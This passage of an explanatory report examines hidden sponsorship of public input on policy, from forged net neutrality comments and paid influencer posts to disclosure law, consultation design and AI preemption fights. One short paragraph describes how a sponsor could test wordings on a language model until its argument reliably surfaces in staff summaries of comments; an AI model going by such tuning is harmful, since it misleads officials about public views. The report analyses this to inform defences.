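Sponsors need records to check that they get what they pay for, and those records can expose them. Urban Legend pays influencers by results, so it has to know whose link a reader clicked. Model Republic followed the links and found that they usually passed through mycreator.studio, with a code identifying the influencer and the campaign, before reaching the promoted page.

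Many of the final addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none listed another source without also listing Urban Legend. *WIRED* had connected the firm to a different address, exc.to, in 2022, and links from that address had passed through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. These separate pieces of evidence support a connection to the firm much more strongly than similar wording alone could. But they don't identify the firm's client, whose name would appear in contracts and invoices that outsiders can't see. A firm that paid a flat fee for each post could also operate without tracked links.

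The operators of Acutus carelessly exposed their methods. The site's public data feed contained internal production records as well as articles. Typically, 44 seconds passed between the first and last corrections to an article, and the operators published it about ten seconds later. Another field preserved the AI's original wording next to a suggested edit. These records were strong evidence that people had given the articles little attention, but a more careful operator could easily have kept them private. Johnston had to rely on much weaker evidence about who paid, namely client lists and overlapping interests.

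Financial filings sometimes show who paid for a campaign, as OpenAI's did for its child safety coalition in California. Usually they show only that one organisation paid another, as with Chevron's $150,000 payment to the Bay Area Council. They are also filed after the payment, and often after the policy decision. If the money passed through a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, the filings don't show where it came from.

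The timing of payments can strengthen the evidence that a company funded a group's campaign. If a company pays a group $10,000 a month for years and the group opposes a rule in one of those months, the payments are weak evidence of a connection. If the payments begin a week before the group's letters and end a week after the vote, a connection is much more likely. Even then, the company may have been supporting a campaign that the group had already planned.

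The surest evidence comes from investigators who can demand contracts, emails and bank records. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* quotes the New York attorney general's office, which called the broadband industry's effort "a secret campaign" that passed off industry-directed comments as "genuine, unpaid public support". Kao had suspected that millions of comments for repeal were fake but could confirm only 1.3 million from their text, while the attorney general attributed 8.5 million to the industry campaign. The comments Kao could not confirm included ordinary-looking form letters, whose wording could not show that the people named on them had never agreed to them.

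### Coordinated, false or paid for?

Investigators may be trying to prove that messages were coordinated, that their senders were false, or that a hidden sponsor paid for them. Proof of one is not proof of the others, as these cases show:

| Case | Coordinated? | False senders? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk upload for net neutrality, July 2017 | Yes, supporters used a shared text | No evidence that most were | No hidden sponsor known |
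| The student's net neutrality comments | Yes, one person filed them with software | Yes, the names were invented | Nobody |
| Broadband for America's comments | Yes | Yes, nearly all | The broadband industry |
| Southern California emails | Yes, a consultant organised them | Some, but the share is unknown | Unknown |
| Australian vaping submissions | Yes, 370 used campaign text | No evidence of it | A tobacco company funded the campaign |
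| Urban Legend's posts about AI | Yes | No, the influencers were real | Mostly unknown |

Treating coordination as proof that comments are fake means dismissing real citizens, and it tempts officials who already want to ignore the comments. An FCC spokesperson said Pew's findings showed why rulemaking "is not a public opinion poll", according to Next TV's *FFTF, Pew Spar Over FCC Net Neutrality Docket Analysis*. The spokesperson was right about the law, but the docket still contained evidence of what some people thought. Kao found fewer than 800,000 comments that were neither duplicates nor part of a group, and in a random sample of 1,000 of them, only three clearly supported repeal. The people who wrote these comments were not a cross-section of the public, but a commissioner could have learned the views of motivated citizens from them.

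Counting only original comments favours people with the time and confidence to write them. Researchers who need detailed comments often filter out short ones. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments from federal AI proceedings because their attachments were under two pages, and individuals had sent about 80% of them. That was reasonable in a study of what commenters cite, but an official who used the same filter to judge public opinion on AI would be excluding mostly comments from individuals.

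A dispute over European tobacco taxes shows how weak the evidence for dismissing respondents can be. *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion piece in The Critic that opposes the taxes, reports that 18,480 people and organisations answered a European Commission consultation, and most opposed higher taxes on vapes and nicotine pouches. Impact Unfiltered, a tobacco control consultancy, said that thousands of the responses used terms created solely by the industry, such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade", and one of its staff suggested that the Commission disregard the results.

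Public health researchers have used "harm reduction" for decades, so its appearance in a response is weak evidence of an industry script. Clearing the Air, a website that favours reduced-risk nicotine products, analysed the responses and found each term in fewer than 1,500, while Impact Unfiltered had reported more than 6,000. It also found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of responses. That doesn't rule out a tool that writes a different reply for each customer, like the one Philip Morris offered in a later consultation. But respondents had to create an account and pass a two-step identity check, which makes it less likely that responses were fabricated in bulk.

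Both sides agree that retailers and consumers coordinated to some extent by sharing the link and sometimes suggesting what to write. Environmental groups do the same on a much larger scale. By Clearing the Air's count, 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 consultation on corporate governance came through copy-and-paste forms set up by large campaign groups, compared with 133 responses to the tobacco tax consultation. If the Commission ignored vapers because somebody had prompted them, it would also have to ignore nearly everyone who asked for stricter rules on companies.

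## Disclosure law and the design of consultations

Much of the dispute over the European tobacco tax consultation was guesswork about who had prompted whom to respond. A law that requires sponsors to identify themselves can replace some of that guesswork with records. Officials can also design consultations so that a hidden sponsor has less to gain.

### What sponsors have to disclose in the United States

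The main federal lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, covers people who contact officials on a client's behalf. A consultant who regularly visits senators' offices about an AI bill must normally register and name the client. But a consultant who spends $5 million only on getting constituents to phone those offices doesn't have to register or report. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explained that firms doing only this "grassroots" work are exempt however much the client pays.

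In 2007, Congress considered modest proposals to make firms register if clients paid them more than $25,000 or $50,000 a quarter, depending on the proposal, to mobilize the public. Groups that campaigned through their own staff and members would have stayed exempt. The Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove the provision. Disclosure law still has this gap, according to *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

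Many states require more. According to the Wiley note, New York and California require reports from groups that spend over $5,000 on such campaigns, and some cities have their own rules. Washington State's law, set out in the Washington State Legislature's *Grass roots lobbying campaigns*, is especially detailed. During a legislative session, a sponsor must register within 24 hours of launching a campaign. It must name the public relations firms it has hired, state what it pays them, and list every contributor of $25 or more. Advertisements that cost $1,000 or more must show the campaign's five largest contributors and, if one of those is a political committee, that committee's three largest donors. Sponsors must register once they spend $1,500 in a month or $3,000 in three months, according to MultiState, a firm that helps companies comply with state lobbying laws.

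Filing deadlines matter as much as the detail sponsors must report. Until Washington legislators changed the law in 2023, sponsors had 30 days to file. Supporters of the change complained at the hearing that a sponsor could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars and report it long after the vote, according to the Washington State Legislature's summary.

Suppose Build American AI had used the $500,000 it received from Leading the Future to run its supporter advertisements about a bill in Washington State. If Leading the Future gave the money for that campaign, the advertisements would have had to name the super PAC and its three largest donors. But the law seems to let an organisation list only itself if it pays from its general funds, so a donor who gives a nonprofit money with no stated purpose could stay hidden, even in a state with strict rules. Another Wiley note, *Donor Disclosure and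 Lobbying* (2025), warns that some states and cities go further and make groups list donors or members when they register to lobby.

The rules differ greatly from one technique to another:

| Technique | What the public can usually find out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist meets members of Congress | The client, the subject and the approximate cost | What they discussed |
| A firm that does no direct lobbying prompts letters to Congress | Nothing under the federal lobbying law | The client, the cost and the number of people contacted |
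| A super PAC advertises | Its donors and spending | The people behind a donor that is itself a company or nonprofit |
| A dark-money group advertises about a policy | The group's name | Its donors |
| A company sponsors a California ballot committee | The sponsor, in the committee's registered name | The sponsor's role in messages that don't mention the ballot measure |
| A company's foundation pays a charity that later comments on a rule | The grant, on a tax form that appears later | Any connection between the grant and the comment |

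OpenAI appeared in the registered name of its child safety coalition because of California's naming rule, but the coalition's later emails to charities did not mention the company.

### Influencers and bots

Rules on paid influencer posts are weaker than rules on most other political advertising. In 2023 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, extended its "paid for by" labels to more online advertising. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that the draft rule would not require paid influencers to disclose payments. Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole*, explains that the commission regarded their posts as personal expression, even when paid for. Two Democratic commissioners objected, arguing that influencers have to disclose when a company pays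 them to endorse toothpaste and should have to do the same for a candidate. Political committees must report what they spend on influencers, but they don't have to name individual creators if they pay them through an agency.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, requires influencers to disclose any "material connection" to a brand, including free gifts. The FTC's powers cover commerce, and how far they extend to political messages is uncertain. *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, guidance for creators from the influencer agency Currant Social, says that they don't apply and that creators may decide for themselves whether to disclose. This is Currant Social's own reading of the law, and the company has an interest in it, though the guidance also says that clients should never press creators to stay silent.

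Build American AI's lifestyle posts show how hard it can be to distinguish political advertising from commercial advertising. A mother explaining how AI keeps her family organised sounds much like someone endorsing a product, but a political group sponsored the post. The scripts about China sounded more political, though they never asked anyone to vote for a candidate.

Some contracts forbid disclosure. Weber describes Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme that offered influencers $8,000 a month and barred them from revealing the arrangement.

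In October 2025, the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to require labels on influencers' political advertisements (*CLC Petitions FEC to Require Disclaimers on Influencers’ Paid Political Ads*, 2025). Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on the subject in July 2026, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that there was still no federal rule.

Austin (2026) reports in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* that only California and Texas had state disclosure rules for influencers at the time. California's regulator has to ask a court to order an influencer to disclose a payment, which can take longer than the campaign. State assembly member Marc Berman proposed letting the regulator impose fines directly, up to $5,000 per violation. New York's legislature was considering a disclosure rule, and bills in Utah and Georgia had failed. One creator told Austin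 that fines and legal fees would hurt people with small audiences most. A law could reduce that burden by making the sponsor liable first, since the sponsor has lawyers and knows whom it paid.

These proposals mainly respond to candidates who pay influencers, such as Tom Steyer in California's race for governor, rather than to the AI campaigns. A creator who praises American AI without mentioning a candidate would probably fall outside most of them. Weber's proposal might reach further, because it covers anything a creator posts as a result of a connection to a political group. Campaign Legal Center, however, wrote its September 2026 recommendations with the AI industry in mind. It wants fuller disclosure of donors, firmer separation between super PACs and candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending. Of these, only fuller disclosure deals with hidden sponsors.

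California also passed a law on bots in 2018. It forbids using an automated account to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law doesn't mention comments to regulators or campaigns about bills, so a bot that posted arguments against an AI bill could be legal if it never mentioned an election.

### The European Union's broader rules

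The European Union's regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, covers paid messages meant to influence laws or regulations as well as those about elections. Each advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor, and readers must be able to find out how much the sponsor paid and which vote or law the message concerns. A paid post attacking a draft EU rule on AI would probably need such a label, but a similar post about a bill in Congress might not.

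As a side effect of the rules, Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU, blaming the cost and uncertainty of complying. A sponsor with a large budget can hire influencers or canvassers instead, but a small charity that relied on cheap online advertisements has fewer alternatives.

The EU's lobbying register also covers more than the American law, because its definition of lobbying includes organising communication campaigns and grassroots initiatives. Organisations that want to meet senior officials generally have to register and publish their budgets and clients. The main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register, which has little effect on groups that don't seek meetings.

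### The right to speak anonymously

American legislators can't simply copy these rules, because the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a proposed school tax in Ohio. Some named the author only as "concerned parents and tax payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving her name off. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* that the state could not fine her for this. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the Court reasoned that an unknown citizen's name and address would have told most voters little of use, and that Ohio could punish fraud directly.

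McIntyre's leaflets resembled astroturfing in that one person had signed as several, but she spent little and had no hidden client. Learning her name would have barely changed how readers judged the leaflets, but they may judge a mother's post about AI quite differently if they learn that it came from a super PAC's nonprofit.

Disclosure can also put people in danger. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its list of members, who faced violence and dismissal if their names became public. Opponents of Washington's 2023 bill raised similar fears about victims of domestic violence, and one witness worried about workers who disagree with their employers. An engineer at an AI company who gives $30 to a campaign for stricter safety rules might reasonably want to hide the donation from the company.

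In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend without limit on independent election advertising but upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one. *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception*, a law review article, notes that the Court relied on an earlier ruling, which held that labels "provide the electorate with information". The Congressional Research Service had concluded in 2008 that courts would probably uphold a narrow federal law on paid grassroots campaigns, since they had upheld several state laws. A group could still win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that its members would face harassment.

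That conclusion has been less secure since 2021, when the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state confidential lists of their major donors, because the state had collected far more names than it needed. Washington's $25 threshold looks vulnerable to the same criticism. If a campaign raised $950,000 from one company and $25 each from 2,000 people, a $10,000 threshold would reveal the source of 95% of the money without exposing any of the small donors. A sponsor could evade that threshold by splitting its gift among shell companies, so a high threshold works only if the law also makes donors reveal who controls them.

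### Evidence on disclosure

In an experiment published in 2013, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an outside group. Those who also learned about the group's donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack, which suggests that they discounted the message once they knew more about who had paid for it. But most voters never look up an advertisement's donors, so a filing in a public database may have no such effect unless a reporter or an opponent uses it.

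Other research suggests that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators allowed for some of the bias but not enough, and their estimates were less accurate than when the incentive was not disclosed.

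People probably discount lobbying messages too little, as they did with advice about a jar of coins, even though a lobbying sponsor already wants to persuade as strongly as it can and opponents can reply. Shaka Smith, an influencer with more than 700,000 followers, began a video for Steyer by saying it was an advertisement. He told Austin that he thought his posts had still made an impact and that few followers had objected. He is not a neutral judge of his own work, but if he is right, disclosure doesn't necessarily ruin an honest campaign or protect the audience.

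### Weighing reasons instead of counting comments

Disclosure leaves officials to work out how much to discount a message. They can avoid part of this problem by ignoring how many people sent it, so that a vendor who forges 10,000 copies of a letter achieves nothing. As Marcum and Paine point out, American law doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments.

ACUS's 2021 recommendations support this way of working without requiring it. ACUS advised agencies to use software that groups identical comments, and to consider posting one example of each form letter as long as they still report the total. It suggested that organisers could send one submission with many signatures. Marcum and Haddad showed that an unchecked version of that option on regulations.gov let anyone inflate the count. ACUS also advised agencies to label comments they know a computer wrote, and to say in the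 final rule if they relied on any.

ACUS recommended letting people ask an agency to remove or anonymise a comment falsely submitted in their name, even after the deadline. This helps only people who find out about the comment, and most people whose names a vendor has misused will never search the docket where it appears.

While ACUS was drafting its advice, the media policy campaign group Free Press worried that it would treat mass comments from real people as a nuisance, but the final text did not. Still, an agency that considers only reasons will give little weight to someone who writes "I don't want this risk near my children" and offers no data. That comment expresses a preference, and how much risk the public should bear is partly a question of preference. Meanwhile, a sponsor who can't gain influence through the number of comments can pay for supporting arguments instead, by commissioning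 studies or funding a charity with expert staff.

ACUS is returning to the subject. Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes a new project on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including with AI. ACUS asked for the public's views in October 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026) gives 28 December as the deadline. Agencies may ignore the recommendations, which ACUS members aren't due to consider until December 2027 or June 2028, and until then the main federal advice on computer-written comments will be from before ChatGPT.

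If staff use a language model to summarise the comments in a docket, a sponsor could test different wordings of its argument on a similar model until the argument reliably appears in the summary. Staff could limit this by reading a random sample of the comments themselves.

### Checking who sent a comment

Agencies that still want to know how many people hold a view have to check that the people exist. The simplest tool, which ACUS recommended, is a test that distinguishes humans from software. ACUS distinguished this from checking identity, since a person can pass the test and then type in someone else's name. A test on regulations.gov protects only the agencies that use the site. Marcum and Paine count 129 agencies that don't, including the FCC, whose own system received the net neutrality comments.

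Identity verification would have stopped most of those forgeries. Commenters might have to enter a code sent by post or log in with a government account. But each step discourages some people more than others. People without a fixed address or accepted documents might be unable to comment, and immigrants might not want to give their details to the government. A paid campaign can help its recruits through every step, while a person acting alone may give up. Verification could therefore reduce forgery but increase the sponsor's share of the genuine comments.

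An agency could let verified people publish under a pseudonym. That would protect the engineer from an employer who reads the docket, though not from a government that misuses the verification records. It would not stop customers from submitting replies written by Philip Morris's tool, because they are real people and could pass verification.

Contacting a random sample of senders puts less of a burden on the public. Discovering that forgery happened takes far fewer answers than estimating how common it is. If a vendor forged 5% of a campaign's comments, 60 answers from randomly chosen senders would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one forgery (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it forged 1%, 200 answers would have an 87% chance. These figures assume that people whose names the vendor misused are as likely to answer as everyone else.

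An agency could deter forgery by announcing such checks in advance, especially if it also tells the sponsor about any false names it finds, so that the sponsor can't truthfully claim ignorance. However, sampling leaves out anonymous commenters, and a sponsor with willing recruits would pass easily.

### Declarations and the tobacco treaty

Governments can also ask consultation respondents who pays them. The strongest precedent is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*, a page from a research group critical of the industry, describes how British governments have applied Article 5.3.

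The 2023 consultation that received the bot responses about vaping also asked people to declare any direct or indirect links to the tobacco industry. Of the almost 28,000 respondents whose answers the government accepted, 307 declared a link. Officials summarised their views separately and then disregarded them when deciding policy. Philip Morris's British subsidiary called the consultation unfair and unlawful, partly because it thought ministers had already made up their minds, but failed to get a judicial review.

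The declaration didn't ask about links to the vaping industry, although all four multinational tobacco companies had belonged to the main British vaping association until that year. It also relied on respondents' honesty, so a respondent who concealed a link got more weight than one who admitted it. Companies could also approach politicians directly. During an earlier Scottish consultation on vaping advertisements, Philip Morris's subsidiary met members of the Scottish Parliament 17 times to discuss the proposals.

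Disregarding respondents with industry links can also discard useful information. When Scotland consulted on how to carry out its ban on disposable vapes in 2024, the Association of Convenience Stores declared such a link and asked for more time to phase out the products. Shopkeepers probably know how long it takes to sell old stock, but the government set aside the association's views along with those of the cigarette companies.

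Excluding industry from consultations would be a bigger drawback for AI policy than for tobacco policy. Governments can write most tobacco rules without help from cigarette makers, but AI companies know things about their own models that regulators can't easily find out elsewhere. AI companies also disagree with one another, and a strict version of the tobacco treaty's Article 5.3 would exclude Anthropic's case for more regulation as well as other companies' case for less.

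Requiring a declaration without excluding anyone would suit AI consultations better. A form could ask whether a company with a stake in the rule has given the respondent money in the past two years, and whether anyone supplied the text. AT&T's grantees would then have had to tell the FCC about their grants or lie. But people can declare only what they know. Charities that received emails from the California coalition that didn't name OpenAI could have answered "no" in good faith, so campaign organisers need to make a declaration too.

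### Polls and citizens' assemblies

A representative poll includes people who would never answer a consultation, and a sponsor can't change its result by recruiting more supporters to write in. An agency planning a rule on AI could commission such a poll, publish the questions beforehand and let both sides object to the wording.

Polls also have limits. If a rule seriously affects one adult in 1,000, a typical sample of 1,000 will contain about one such person, who may have more at stake than the other 999 combined. Many respondents will be hearing about the subject for the first time. Sponsors can also commission polls. According to Tobacco Tactics, the Scottish Grocers' Federation paid for two surveys that found favourable views of vaping and used them in its campaigning around the consultation on advertisements. An official who receives such a poll should ask to see every question, including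 any whose answers the sponsor left out.

A citizens' assembly deals with the lack of information. Organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lot, balanced by age, sex and region, and give them several weekends to question experts and discuss what to recommend. In 2017 Ireland's assembly, made up of 99 such members and a judge as chair, recommended legalising abortion. Voters agreed by about two to one the next year.

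A hundred people are too few to measure opinion precisely, since the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if everyone invited took part. Many decline, particularly those who work weekends or care for relatives, and offering payment and childcare only partly solves this. Selection can also go wrong, as it did in 2018, when the Irish assembly removed seven replacement members after learning that a polling company's recruiter had found them through acquaintances.

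A sponsor would find it hard to influence 100 people chosen by lot, but it could try to influence the few experts who brief them. If a company funded three of the five experts who explain AI to an assembly, the members could reach a sincere and well-argued conclusion from a one-sided account. Companies can also pay for the whole exercise, as Meta has done with large public forums on generative AI, which Stanford researchers helped to run. Whoever pays for a forum can limit what it discusses. The organisers of an independent assembly could publish every expert's funding and let members call their own witnesses.

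Assemblies are too slow and expensive to hold for every draft rule on a narrow subject like water heaters. They make more sense for a question that many later rules will depend on, such as how much risk from advanced AI people would accept in return for its benefits. Regulators could use the answer for several years, although a sponsor that disliked it could argue throughout that time that public opinion had changed.

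## What distorted input could do to the governance of advanced AI

Few decisions about AI involve a citizens' assembly. Officials mostly gather public input through ordinary channels, and its influence varies greatly between them. A local vote can stop a data centre, while thousands of comments on a federal plan may not change it.

### Where AI policy uses public input

| Decision | Input that officials or companies receive | How much it seems to count |
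|---|---|---|
| Whether Congress overrides state AI laws | Polls, letters, groups' statements, elections | Some, mainly through lawmakers' fear of voters; nobody has measured it |
| State safety bills | Hearings, letters, polls, expert feedback | Some, though organised groups supply most of it |
| Federal requests for comment | Written comments | Little for individuals, perhaps more for organisations |
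| Local measures on data centres | Votes | Decisive where the vote is binding |
| How a company's models should behave | Surveys and forums run by the company | As much as the company chooses |

The best-documented request for comment is for the 2025 AI Action Plan, a White House document on how to keep America ahead in AI. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, counted 10,068 submissions, about 93% of them from individuals. Around 95% of the individuals wrote about copyright, and many were worried about artists. *AI in every home*, by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the comments with the finished plan and found that the plan didn't mention copyright. President Trump raised the subject in a speech announcing the plan, but only to argue that enforcement shouldn't hold back innovation.

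Organisations did better, as the plan took up several of their most common requests, including AI education and more electricity for data centres, though it left out a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses. The administration was already promoting data centres, so the match doesn't show that the comments had any effect. Researchers also concentrated on organisations. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examined what technology companies, investors, universities and civil society groups had asked for.

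The White House (2025) said the "huge volume" of individuals' comments reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". By IFP's count, more than 90% of these comments were short and negative and made no substantive proposal. Officials can therefore cite a large total as a sign of public engagement even when most commenters wanted something else.

Other AI consultations have drawn far fewer people. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three and counted 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to what they heard.

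State consultations also draw few responses. Experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at the governor's request, and it influenced the state's AI safety law that year. Its draft drew just over 60 responses. Universities, industry and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them, leaving at most a quarter from everyone else. The working group wanted expert advice and didn't treat the responses as a poll. But a sponsor who arranged 20 more responses from groups that looked independent would have supplied about a quarter of the new total.

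### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies make some decisions without governments, including how their own models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one of the principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules it used to train its Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their judgements with its own written rules, and changed some of the rules.

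An outside sponsor would find these exercises hard to flood because the company picks the participants. The company itself has much more influence over the result, since it writes the questions, decides which statements to merge or remove, and can ignore any answer it dislikes. Both exercises were about how a model should treat its users. They did not cover whether the company should build or release a more powerful model, where its interests and the public's are most likely to differ.

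That is a reasonable limit for a study of chatbot behaviour. It would become misleading if a company told legislators that the public's help in writing its rules made laws less necessary, because a thousand people who agree that a chatbot should be polite have not consented to anything else it might do.

### The argument in four steps

The worry about hidden campaigns and advanced AI rests on four claims:

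1. Officials use public input when they make decisions about AI.
2. People with a stake in those decisions can change the input.
3. Officials often can't tell that someone has changed it.
4. Some of the resulting decisions are hard to reverse.

If all four are true of the same decision, a hidden campaign could leave a country with an AI policy that its public didn't want and can't easily undo. The campaign would also have to shift the input far enough to change the decision, an assumption people seldom state.

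The claim that officials use public input is strongest for binding local votes, weaker for Congress, and weakest for federal comments. The White House disregarded 9,000 comments on copyright, so it would presumably have disregarded 9,000 forged ones too. Forgery may therefore have little effect on such decisions, but only because genuine comments have little effect either.

There is much less doubt that interested parties can change the input. The campaign against Southern California's gas appliance rules sent about twice as many emails to one regional agency as the whole country sent to the White House about AI. To change a vote, however, a sponsor has to persuade people. Birhane and colleagues mention a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign by Meta that presented data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. Such advertising has obvious limits, since many local measures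 against data centres passed in November 2026.

How easily officials can spot a campaign depends on the form it takes. About 40% of the individuals who commented on the Action Plan, some 3,700 people, were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, so nobody could have contacted them to check. Software can help detect copied text, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies also use it to flag near-duplicates that an AI system produced for a single sponsor.

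Screening for duplicate comments would do little about organisations, whose comments rarely look like copies. IFP took its policy recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations and set aside those from individuals. Funding ten credible groups would influence an analysis like this more than sending 10,000 emails.

### Which mistakes would last

The Action Plan would be easy to replace. It has no legal force, and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the day he returned to office.

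Preemption lasts longer, though it may not be permanent. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override some state AI laws for three years. Congress could extend that period, as it did with a 1998 law that barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access. That ban was also initially set for three years, but Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. Once companies have planned around a temporary law, they have a strong reason to lobby for its renewal.

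The three years may also matter in themselves. In a letter opposing the draft, a coalition that included Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising, said they could be "the most consequential years this technology will ever have". The coalition may be right, but the draft contains federal safety requirements, so the public would lose only what state laws would have added to them. That loss could be large or small.

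Decisions about open-weight models are the hardest to undo, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Aaronson and Moreno studied an American consultation on these models, in which the whole public record was only 326 submissions. Of these, 81 came from anonymous individuals, who strongly favoured open models. The agency that ran the consultation later advised against restricting such models for the time being, though there is no evidence that anyone organised the anonymous comments or that they swayed the agency.

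Strict rules can outlive their usefulness too. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that fear of new technologies, from the printing press onwards, has led legislators to pass laws that protect established companies and that agencies are slow to update. If he is right, a hidden campaign that exaggerated the dangers of AI could also do lasting harm. Dickinson would rather let courts apply general law to AI, case by case. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, so they are poorly suited to the disasters that safety rules are meant to prevent.

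### From a slogan to a bill

The Great American AI Act also makes it possible to check how far campaign messages spread. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft. For three years, it would override state laws on the development of certain AI models, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and accept outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought this did too little.

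The main argument for preemption is that companies can't cope with a "patchwork" of state laws. Supporters were already using the word in mid-2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a pause on state AI laws to a budget bill. That June, the technology trade association TechNet published a poll, *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), in which 76% of voters preferred a single national policy "after learning about AI development laws". The poll also connected the patchwork to China, and 67% were concerned that differing state laws would make it harder for America to win the AI race.

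Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee collected endorsements of the pause in a press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. One came from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, which said a patchwork would "strangle innovation & crush startups". The title accurately attributes the support to conservatives and businesses, not to the public. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes the pause as unpopular in both parties.

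The campaign continued in October 2025, when Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, which planned to advertise for federal regulation in place of state regulation. TechNet's *New Poll* found in November that 75% of voters still wanted one national policy. In January 2026 a group of organisations wrote to Congress, asking it to override certain state laws temporarily and saying that a lasting national approach should reflect "the interests of all Americans" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). The copy published by Independent Women (2026) lists Nathan Leamer of Build American AI among the signatories.

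The draft appeared five months later. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin, a supporter of the draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". TechNet's poll question the year before also combined the ideas of falling behind China and a patchwork of state laws.

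The evidence goes no further than that resemblance. Houchin's remark doesn't appeal to public opinion. Obernolte and Trahan made their own case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites no poll, petition or letter from a constituent. They argue that the risks of AI cross state lines and that companies need clarity. A lawmaker could arrive at these reasons without any campaign.

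The shared wording doesn't prove much either. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, complained about the "patchwork" to Cruz's committee in September 2025, a month before Build American AI launched. By then, politicians, lobbyists and advocacy groups had been repeating the word for months. But lobbyists may have shown lawmakers the polls or Build American AI's list of supporters in private meetings, which would leave no public trace.

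Opponents of the draft cited the public's views more directly. State lawmakers told Congress about the concerns of their constituents, including parents, artists and local communities. An earlier survey, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, found that 70% of voters didn't want Congress to stop states from regulating AI and technology.

A lawmaker could therefore cite a large majority for voting either way. Both majorities could be real. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 46% (76 + 70 − 100) would have wanted one national policy and also objected to Congress stopping the states. But each sponsor gave people a reason to agree with it. TechNet told them about AI laws before asking, and Common Sense Media's question mentioned that a ban could weaken protections for children. Neither result shows what voters would have said without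 the prompt.

Congress hasn't settled the matter. In July 2026, House members introduced a separate bill that took audits and transparency reports from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In late November, EPIC was still fighting every federal attempt at preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

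### Tobacco, oil and AI

Much of what is known about hidden campaigns comes from tobacco and oil, and AI resembles them in some important ways. In all three industries, a few companies gain a great deal from weak rules, while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. Suppose a rule would cost one company $600 million and be worth $4 to each of 300 million people. Hardly anyone would write to Congress over $4, even though the public would gain twice what the company lost.

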